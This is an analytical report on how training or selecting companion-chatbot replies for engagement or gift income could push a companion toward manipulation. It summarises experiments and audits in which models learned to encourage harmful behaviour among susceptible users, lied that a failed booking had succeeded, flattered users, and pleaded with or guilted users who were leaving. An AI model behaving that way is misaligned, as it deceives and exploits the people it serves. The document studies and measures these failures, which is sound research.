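The process starts with a log of how users react to each reply. Some reactions are deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Others are by-products of using the app, such as sending another message or regenerating a reply. Engineers turn each reaction into a label, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad.

A label applies only to a reply that someone has already seen. To score new replies, engineers fit a reward model to millions of labeled examples. In the simplest case it estimates:

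score = probability that the user reacts well to reply y in conversation x

The company can then use the scores to select replies or to train the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes several replies and the app sends the one with the highest score, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. For training, engineers can use high-scoring replies as examples or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

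A gift would enter at the start of this process, as one more reaction to log. The rest could stay the same, with a different score:

gift score = probability of a gift × average size of the gift if one arrives

Suppose a user mentions a good weekend with friends, and the chatbot writes two possible replies, with invented odds for each. The cheerful reply has an 80% chance of keeping the conversation going and a 1% chance of bringing a $5 gift. The jealous reply, in which the companion sounds left out, has a 70% chance of keeping the conversation going and a 2% chance of bringing a $10 gift. An app that selects for continued conversation would send the cheerful reply, but one that selects for gift income would send the jealous reply, because it brings in 20 cents on average instead of 5. A company could end up with a jealous companion this way without anyone asking for one.

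Nie and colleagues report that Meta's engineers tried five user reactions as signals for training the company's AI characters: continuing the conversation, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The models they used predict whether a given reaction will follow a chatbot's reply. None of the five reactions is a purchase, but a model could predict gifts in the same way.

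Meta's reward models could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply, because users approved of replies at different rates in different kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A gift model might similarly learn to recognize heavy spenders. That would matter little in best-of-N selection, where every candidate reply goes to the same user. It would matter more when choosing training examples. Meta kept a reply only if its score passed a threshold, and a threshold on gift scores could fill the training data with heavy spenders' conversations.

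It is also hard to tell which reply prompted a gift that arrives hours later. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a sales chatbot with a similar problem. The paper treats a dialogue as a series of decisions, and the reward can come at the end, when the customer adopts a product. A relationship with a companion can last for months, so the credit for one gift might have to be divided among thousands of replies.

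### Chai's live experiment

The companion app Chai tested this approach on real users and published the results in March 2023. Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, which is small by today's standards, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and a reward model picked one.

The main test ran for 30 days and compared three versions of the app, each with a different reward model, with a fourth version that had none. Each version had its own group of new users, and groups in such tests had at least 10,000 people. The changes below are relative to the version without a reward model.

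| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would have stayed until day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The margin of error on each retention figure was about 4.5 percentage points.

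The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A company that picks a convenient signal may therefore improve that signal without improving what it cares about most. Gifts could have the same problem, since replies that bring in gifts this week might drive away people who would have stayed for a year.

Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum, and a reward model that predicted which replies would get four stars had almost no effect on conversation length. A model that predicted which replies would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking excellent ones. Gift records would be poorly suited to identifying bad replies, because they show what pleased a few payers but not what annoyed everyone else.

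Reward models also worked better with more data, and one trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%. If gifts were as rare as in Kwai's livestream data, that many examples would include only about 2,400 gifts.

The experiment measured how much people used Chai but not whether they were better off. It also did not examine how the replies changed, so it cannot show whether the more successful chatbot was kinder, funnier or needier.

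In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues were more cautious about user reactions and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. One reason was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter.

Meta also found that training a chatbot to score well on a reward model can go too far. The reward model based on user traffic scored version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but engagement fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters. The chatbot had also started to use far more emojis. Meta then aimed to keep that rate below 65%, and engagement rose again in later versions. A company training on gifts would have the same reason to hold back if its income fell, but it would get no such warning if manipulating users raised its income.

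### What models learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the good and bad examples.

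At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior in some way. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy-like chats and agreeing with extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told users their trip was booked.

The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Most were independent people who rewarded good advice. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for supporting harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior among them while giving the others appropriate advice. It picked up on cues in each user's background, even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

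This result is the most relevant to gifts. In the earlier example of personas A and B, the company had to decide to show heavy spenders a needier character, but in this experiment training produced a similar split without anyone planning it. Payment could strengthen the effect, because a large gift can count for more in training than a small one, while each thumbs-up counts the same. However, heavy spenders are not necessarily susceptible people, and the experiment did not simulate spending.

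The harmful behavior was difficult to remove. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats the model went from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk people out of their trips.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect much of the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model. An auditor posing as an ordinary, independent user would probably find nothing wrong either.

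It is less certain that real people would produce the same result, because the simulated users were much simpler and the therapy chats lasted for only one reply. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this training was too unstable to increase the harm. They found similar behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, so it was not unique to Llama. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to single out a small group of users, but it does not show how often commercial training has this effect.

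### OpenAI's flattering update

A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI publicly released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

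The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025. By April 27, it had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

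An A/B test is a poor safeguard against flattery because people may like being flattered. A test that measured gifts would have the same weakness, and the extra income would give the company another reason to release the model. OpenAI's change was visible across ordinary conversations, but if a companion flattered only its heaviest spenders, the company might take much longer to notice.

### Four weeks with relationship-seeking models

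The best evidence on attachment comes from a trial that varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% of those who began the conversations finished.

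The researchers controlled the chatbot with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it processed text:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ at one of five levels from −1 to 1. Positive values made the chatbot warmer, more humorous and more likely to disclose "personal" details or claim feelings. Negative values made it cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

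The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

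The relationship-seeking versions lost much of their appeal over the month. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the 20th session the gap was only four points. Sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, rose over the same period. It rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

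A seven-day A/B test, like the ones Meta uses, would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a relationship-seeking companion in the longer run. But if the growing separation distress leads people to spend, a company could keep earning money from users even as they enjoy the companion less. The trial did not test this, because participants received £12 an hour and had nothing to buy. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people how much they would pay for a month's access, up to £30, but left the answers out of their overall preference score because the scale was different.

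Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and fell at the maximum. This suggests that the most relationship-seeking companion would not earn the most, at least from the average user. The evidence is weaker for heavy spenders, whose preferences could be very different.

About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while becoming sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign of dependency, and estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed personal matters, as they would with a companion, the estimate was one in 11. But this is far from a diagnosis of addiction, because the classification depends only on whether each feeling rose or fell, and even a very small change could count.

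Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely for the average person. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This could mean they missed out on a benefit, since their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a separate study who used the chatbot only once.

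The trial also cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

### Other trials of benefit and harm

Several experiments, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), have found that companions help with loneliness. De Freitas, who worked on that paper, summarizes the results in his review. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-focused AI assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. The relief was temporary, but it also appeared in a week-long study.

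De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students without one. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either the companion app Replika or word games. After 21 days, Replika had not significantly changed its users' social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a larger impact on their social lives, but the researchers did not assign anyone to see it that way. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

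The clearest sign of harm comes from a trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. Those with a chatbot used it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference seemed to arise because the sycophantic chatbot made its users feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. These users did not spend less time with other people.

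In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try all three chatbots and choose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, often because they felt it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed a sycophantic chatbot less. The most likely explanation is that the conversations were about different subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants wanted help with economic decisions, where a wrong answer could be costly, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were talking about their own lives. Companion users are more like the second group.

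Three or four weeks may also be too short to detect harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. But the study did not assign anyone to use the app, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for those who dropped out.

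Many of these results are compatible because the trials compared different things. The loneliness experiments mostly compared a companion with a solitary activity, and found that the companion helped. Kirk and colleagues compared a warmer chatbot with a colder one, and found more attachment but no gain in wellbeing. The second comparison is more relevant to gift income, which would give a company a reason to make users more attached to a companion they already have. The evidence that this helps users is much weaker than the evidence that having a companion does.

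### Payment as the reward

The experiments closest to training on gifts involve selling and advertising, as with the haggling model in *Learning to Sell*. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. When the goal was sales, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, and when the goal was social media engagement, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

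*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Meta model that writes versions of an advertisement and was trained on how real people responded to past ads. In a large A/B test, advertisers who used it got significantly higher click-through rates. This shows that training on a commercial outcome is practical at a large scale, though the model wrote single messages and did not have the months a companion has to learn what a particular person responds to.

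An experiment on gifts could begin with four copies of the same companion model:

- **No further training.** This copy would show how the model behaves without a new reward.
- **Conversation.** The reward would be 1 whenever the user continued chatting.
- **Number of gifts.** The reward would be 1 for each gift, whatever its size.
- **Value of gifts.** The reward would be the amount the user spent.

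Researchers could first train the copies on simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, and give those users budgets based on real spending records. This would test whether the reward for value makes a model act needier toward heavy spenders, but not what real people would pay for, because simulated users would send gifts only for reasons built into the simulation.

The next step would be a trial that gives adults a small weekly allowance to keep or spend on gifts, so that they would give up real money but could not go into debt. Researchers would count how often each companion asked for gifts, expressed jealousy or became warmer after a payment, and compare heavy spenders with everyone else. They would also measure wellbeing and separation distress for several months, including after access ended.

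Such a trial would need many participants. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each level of λ. If 2% of people were unusually susceptible, each group would include only about eight of them. Including 100 susceptible people in each group would take 5,000 participants per companion, or 20,000 in total. The allowance would also prevent the extreme spending seen on livestreams.

If the copies trained on gifts behaved like the one trained on conversation, gifts would add little to the incentives that advertising and subscriptions already create. If only the copy trained on the value of gifts became needy toward heavy spenders, a company could reduce that neediness by limiting how much any one person's spending counts in training.

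## What audits and user studies find in companion apps on sale

Companion apps on sale already show several traits that gift income would favor. Some characters react warmly to purchases, some become more intimate as users reach higher levels, and many try to stop users from leaving. But characters in apps that earn little or nothing from gifts also plead with users to stay, so any income that depends on keeping users may be enough to cause this.

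The two main audits together cover ten apps, a small part of the market. *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem* (Kohno, Qin and Brigham) identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

For *Playing Games with My Heart*, a team led from Trinity College Dublin recorded what a new user of a companion app would see. The team listed more than 130 apps, looked for those that simulate a relationship with a customizable character, and picked the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script in each app, in three stages:

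1. Sign up and create a character.
2. Explore the app without paying, which included sending a few messages and opening the shops, games and settings.
3. Buy a small amount of in-app currency and then a subscription, try the paid features, and follow the steps to cancel.

The script also included breaks of 4 and 25 hours, to see what notifications the apps would send.

At least two people then went through each recording and marked dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer users toward the seller's benefit at the cost of their own welfare. They found 276:

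- 87 affected the flow of information, because the app hid, delayed or misstated something the user needed to know. Nomi and Replika, for example, did not make clear what a subscription includes.
- 100 affected the user's choices. Just over half of these made one option more prominent than another, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a small X.
- 89 fitted neither group. HiWaifu, for example, shows a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat.

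The team also marked 171 cases of human-like presentation. The most common were characters with feelings or desires (61 cases) and characters who could act in the physical world (46), for example by going out for coffee with the user. The model generated 84 of the cases. Another 67 came from the design of the app, so designers produced them directly, without any training on users' behavior. The remaining 20 could have come from either.

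These counts depend on judgment, and the researchers disagreed about 12% of the patterns in the last group. The counts also give a small X button the same weight as a character who begs. Because the walk-throughs were short, they show how the apps treat new users but not people who have used them for a year.

### Where payment affects the character

Replika has the most direct link between money and the character's behavior, because its avatar reacts warmly to purchases. The Dublin team could not agree on whether a character thanking the user for a purchase counts as a dark pattern. Thanking someone for a present is ordinary politeness between people, and human streamers do it constantly, but a companion app's thanks come from the company that keeps the money. A character that grew warmer as the user spent more would be more worrying, but the researchers bought too little to test for this.

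Paradot charges for intimacy, in the form of a companion that seems to know and understand the user better. It describes the companion that subscribers get as "smarter, more emotionally aware". Users also learn that their companion is forming memories of them, but when they try to view these, they see an offer to upgrade.

In Linky, Paradot and Replika, certain user actions raise a relationship level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. In Paradot, users collect "relationship points". The researchers did not use the apps long enough to reach the later levels, so it is unclear how much closeness the apps reserve for those levels. All three apps also give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky places this reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collects it also sees the subscription offer.

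Linky has the most obvious gambling features. Its users can spend in-app currency on gacha cards, and its game center includes slot machines. These features offer users a gamble more than closeness, and they could bring in money from heavy spenders even if the characters never asked for anything.

HiWaifu can show another ad whenever a user opens a chat, so it has an incentive to get people to start many conversations. The app encourages this by suggesting similar characters when a user closes a chat. A company that relied on gifts would have more reason to deepen a user's relationship with one character, because people probably spend more on a character they love than on one they have just met.

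### Earning affection on Xingye

*Gamifying intimacy* (Ge and Hu, 2025) examines levels and card draws in Xingye, MiniMax's companion app in China, over nine months. The study used autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience. From May 2024 to January 2025, one of the researchers spent at least two hours a day on the app, chatting casually, seeking emotional support and role-playing romance. They saved the conversations and kept journals of their reactions.

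On Xingye, users earn affection points by interacting with a character repeatedly. The points unlock new storylines and changes to the companion's appearance. Progress depends on consistency rather than skill. Ge and Hu compare this to the "grind" of a role-playing game, where players repeat simple tasks to strengthen a character. They argue that users may come to see a missed day as a personal failure. This is plausible, but they did not interview other users to check.

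Users earn affection points for time spent with a companion, and the apps earn money from card draws. The two are connected because chatting also earns some free draws. A user can therefore spend months building affection at no charge and then have a strong reason to want a rare picture of that companion. Still, top-ups supply so little of Xingye and Talkie's combined income that this design has not made either app dependent on heavy spenders.

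Xingye also lets users sell one another the characters they create for virtual tokens. This is a small example of a market in which creators could copy whatever earns the most. Ge and Hu argue that creators may move toward standard ideas of a desirable partner, but did not measure whether this has happened.

Buyers would find it hard to check what they were getting. Each character has a public profile, but settings that only the creator can see control its personality and speech. A creator could write jealousy or neediness into those settings while describing a calm and supportive partner in the profile.

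Users can later rewrite parts of a conversation, for example to remove a jealous remark they disliked. Ge and Hu see this as real influence over the relationship, although the company sets its limits. Their study describes two researchers' experience and includes no spending records. It shows how the app connects affection to effort, but not whether paying changed what the companion said.

### What companions say when users leave

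At the end of its test, the Dublin team told each companion that the user was going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The Linky and Replika characters expressed concern and asked why. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but then walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression.

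Testing each app with one message gives very little evidence. A larger audit by De Freitas and his colleagues found manipulation in 31% of Replika's replies to a goodbye. At that rate, a single test message would miss the manipulation about two times in three.

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond while they are still there. De Freitas and his colleagues searched three sets of conversations for expressions such as "bye" and "gtg". They found them in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

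For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the replies were manipulative.

| App | Shows ads | Sells premium add-ons | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
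| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. The difference between Talkie and Replika is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie could be.

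The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the character implied that leaving would hurt it, in 20% it pressed the user for an answer, and in 16% it hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, it described physically holding the user back, and in 3% it carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic. Only about a fifth of the manipulative replies relied on the kind of emotional need that gift income might favor.

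### Which farewells work, and what they cost

De Freitas and his colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or stay up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 others saw a reply in an imagined conversation and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

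| Companion's reply | Average time stayed after the reply | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
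| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" produced the 14-fold increase in messages mentioned earlier, but it kept people in the chat less than a minute and a half longer than a neutral goodbye did.

Curiosity helped explain why that reply worked, while anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include these attempts to leave.

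Saying "I need you!" was the least effective of the five tactics, and it made people almost as likely to want to quit the app as grabbing them by the arm did. This counts against the prediction that a company selecting for income would end up with needy characters. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and his colleagues point out that guilt usually arises in closer relationships. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people grew sadder over time about parting from the chatbots. Neediness might therefore work better on a longtime user than on a new one.

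The researchers compared 5-minute conversations with 15-minute ones and found no difference, but they tested only the "one more thing" reply, which depends on curiosity. The participants also had nothing to buy. Someone who feels guilty about leaving might send a gift and then leave anyway, which would bring in money without lengthening the conversation.

Backlash would discourage only the cruder tactics. People who saw the character grab the user's arm were much more likely to say they would warn others about the app and that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and didn't detectably worsen any of these ratings. Recognizing the tactic offers some protection. *The Prompt* (Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2026) reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. But these ratings come from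 an imagined conversation, and people who say they would quit an app often keep using it.

### When the relationship lasts for months

Chen and Hiniker studied people with stronger attachments. Their 16 participants, from seven countries, had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and most had stayed in them for months. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

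The most disturbing case involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Her companion insulted her, told her not to wear a dress to a party and, when she wanted to break up, threatened to kill himself. She said this scared her and made her afraid to try another AI relationship, so the industry may have lost a customer. Another user had created the companion, modeling him on a mentally ill character from a book. The threat may therefore have come from that user's description of him rather than from anything the company had selected for.

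Other companions acted needy in less extreme ways. One woman who used Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app, told her companion each morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really meant it. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after her exams said its farewell "made me second-guess everything." When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

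ChatGPT, a general assistant with no gift shop, made a similar plea. A 24-year-old man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He may have encouraged this persona, but the example shows that a companion can sound needy without gift income.

The clearest link to money in these interviews comes from the woman whose quarrels with her companion used up her free messages. Chen and Hiniker call such behavior a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", a design that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Their interviews cannot show whether a company intended it. They also acknowledge that they saw only the chats participants chose to share, that some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and that stigma may have kept others from taking part.

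A companion's pleading can make it harder for users to end the relationship well. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting their companion or leaving it idle. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people reached closure more easily when they chose the ending and saw it as final. People who blamed the company for a change and thought it was reversible could spend a long time trying to get their old companion back.

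Bad endings may have a less deliberate cause. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that short product cycles leave designers little time to test the later stages of a relationship. A company might therefore release a companion without noticing that it handles goodbyes badly.

### What users value

Chen and Hiniker's participants also described benefits. One autistic man felt understood by a companion that claimed to have had similar family problems. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it because the conversations helped his mental health. He had also tried to leave the companion app Kindroid but gone back, partly because its characters seemed so lifelike.

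A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her AI companion a photo of the place. He recommended a nearby restaurant and said he had eaten there with colleagues. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, even though she knew he had made up the visit. The Replika user with exams said her companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, and told her she would always have the companion too.

App store reviews show a similar pattern. The Dublin team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of its five apps from April 2025 to April 2026. For each type of behavior, the researchers read the 20 reviews of each app that most closely matched a description of that behavior. For human-like behavior, they found an average of 5.5 relevant positive reviews and 3.2 relevant negative ones per app. For crashes, poor memory and other performance problems, they found an average of 13.6 relevant reviews per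 app.

Some users enjoy the same human-like qualities that can make a companion's plea hard to ignore. Reviews are a poor way to detect manipulation, though, because people can't complain about a tactic they haven't noticed.

### Whether gift-like features go with more manipulation

If gift-like features were the main cause of manipulation, apps that sell presents for the character or tie closeness to levels should have more of it. The Dublin team's counts give only slight support to this idea. (The table adds up its three groups of dark patterns for each app.)

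| App | Sells items for the character | Relationship levels | Dark patterns | Human-like presentation | Reply to a user about to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Clothes and furniture | Yes | 63 | 51 cases | Asked why |
| Linky | No shop, but has card draws | Yes | 59 | 18 cases | Asked why |
| HiWaifu | No, mainly chat decorations | No | 53 | 19 cases | Reproached the user, then walked away |
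| Paradot | Clothes and room items | Yes | 51 | 58 cases | Sent a picture without text |
| Nomi | No | No | 50 | 25 cases | Pleaded |

Nomi, the only one of the five apps with no shop or levels for its character to promote, had the fewest dark patterns, but only one fewer than Paradot, which has both. Even if shops and levels had no effect, Nomi would have a one-in-five chance of having the fewest. Nomi also made the strongest plea. All five apps use an in-app currency, so Nomi is not a perfect example of an app without small purchases.

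Human-like presentation differs much more between the apps. Replika and Paradot, the two that sell clothes and furnishings for the character, had at least twice as many cases of it as any other app. Selling these items may encourage a company to make its character more human-like, since users have more reasons to buy things for a character with a body, a home and opinions. Or the company may have built a lifelike character first, which made it easier to sell clothes for it. Even if sales had no connection to human-likeness, those two apps would rank highest by chance one time in ten.

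The farewell audit suggests that gifts are not the main cause of manipulation. Talkie's companions manipulated users in 57% of farewells, although Talkie and Xingye together earned most of their money from advertising and only about 5% from top-ups. Advertising doesn't explain the results either, because Chai also shows ads and its rate was only 13.5%.

Chai's companions were the least manipulative of the five that sell add-ons, which is also surprising because the company had published experiments in which it chose replies to increase engagement and retention. Perhaps pleading did not help Chai keep its users, or the company changed its system after 2023. The researchers also tested Chai through a developer interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

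Flourish was the only app with no manipulative replies and the only one without premium add-ons. It is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. Its income, purpose and design all differ from those of the other apps, so the audit can't show which of these factors explains the lack of manipulative replies.

User-made characters also complicate the comparison. In PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of which would have been possessive or dramatic because their creators wrote them that way. If users like such characters, their popularity could produce a high rate of pleading even without payments. Replika's 31% is easier to attribute to the company, because the researchers created new companions there.

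The underlying language model could also affect whether a companion app pressures users to stay, but such pressure isn't inevitable. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests how language models behave as companions, includes pressure to stay among the harms it measures. In one of its example conversations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays a bartender whose customer wants to pay and walk home alone. The bartender closes the tab and wishes the customer a safe trip. One conversation can't establish how often the model behaves this way, but it suggests that an app built on a general model could let users leave without pressure if its developer wanted it to.

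Together, the two audits fit better with the view that any income tied to retention can produce pleading. They do not rule out an additional effect from gifts, because no app in either audit is known to depend on gift income, and neither audit compared heavy spenders with other users.

Following one app as it changes how it earns money would be more informative than comparing five apps that differ in many ways. Researchers could send a companion app 200 goodbyes before it starts selling gifts and another 200 a few months after. A change of about ten percentage points in the share of manipulative replies would be large enough to distinguish from chance. They would also need to test similar apps that had not added gifts, in case a new language model had changed how all of them replied to goodbyes.

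## How regulators have treated livestream tipping

China has regulated livestream tipping since at least 2020. Its first rules limited who could tip and how much, and later rules also restrict how platforms display payments and how streamers ask for them. The US state of Utah and the District of Columbia have sued TikTok over its Live feature, and European consumer authorities have issued guidance on in-app currency.

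Several of the Chinese rules target behavior that gift income might encourage in a companion AI, such as staging distress and reserving closeness for people who pay. There is little evidence so far that the rules have reduced this behavior on livestreams.

### Real names, limits and a ban for minors

In November 2020, China's National Radio and Television Administration ordered platforms to verify the identity of streamers and viewers, for example with face recognition. *Notice issued for real-name management of livestreams, online shows* (Zhao, 2020) reports that minors and people not registered under their real names could no longer tip.

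Platforms also had to limit the size of each tip and the total a viewer could tip per day and per month. A viewer who reached half of the daily or monthly limit would get a reminder and have to confirm, for instance by text message, before tipping again. At the limit, the platform would suspend the viewer's tipping. If a platform chose a monthly limit of 10,000 yuan, a viewer would have to confirm at 5,000 and stop at 10,000.

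The notice also made streamers wait to receive their tips, and it required the platform to return the tips to viewers if the streamer broke the law, according to 中国日报网's *网络直播新规* (2020). Refunds can arrive too late to influence a companion company's A/B test. A similar waiting period could help with this if the company counted only the gifts that nobody had reclaimed when the period ended.

In May 2022, four government bodies restated the ban on tips from minors in more detail. China Daily's *Minors barred from buying gifts for livestreamers* (2022) reports that platforms had to stop minors from topping up their accounts or buying gifts, and could not create gifts likely to entice them. Services for minors had to end at 10 p.m. If a minor had bought gifts through an adult's account, the platform had to investigate and refund the money. The rules also barred children under 16 from performing.

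### The campaign against false personas

On October 28, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against tipping abuses in both group and private livestreams, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Government Launches Campaign to Regulate Livestream Tipping* (2025).

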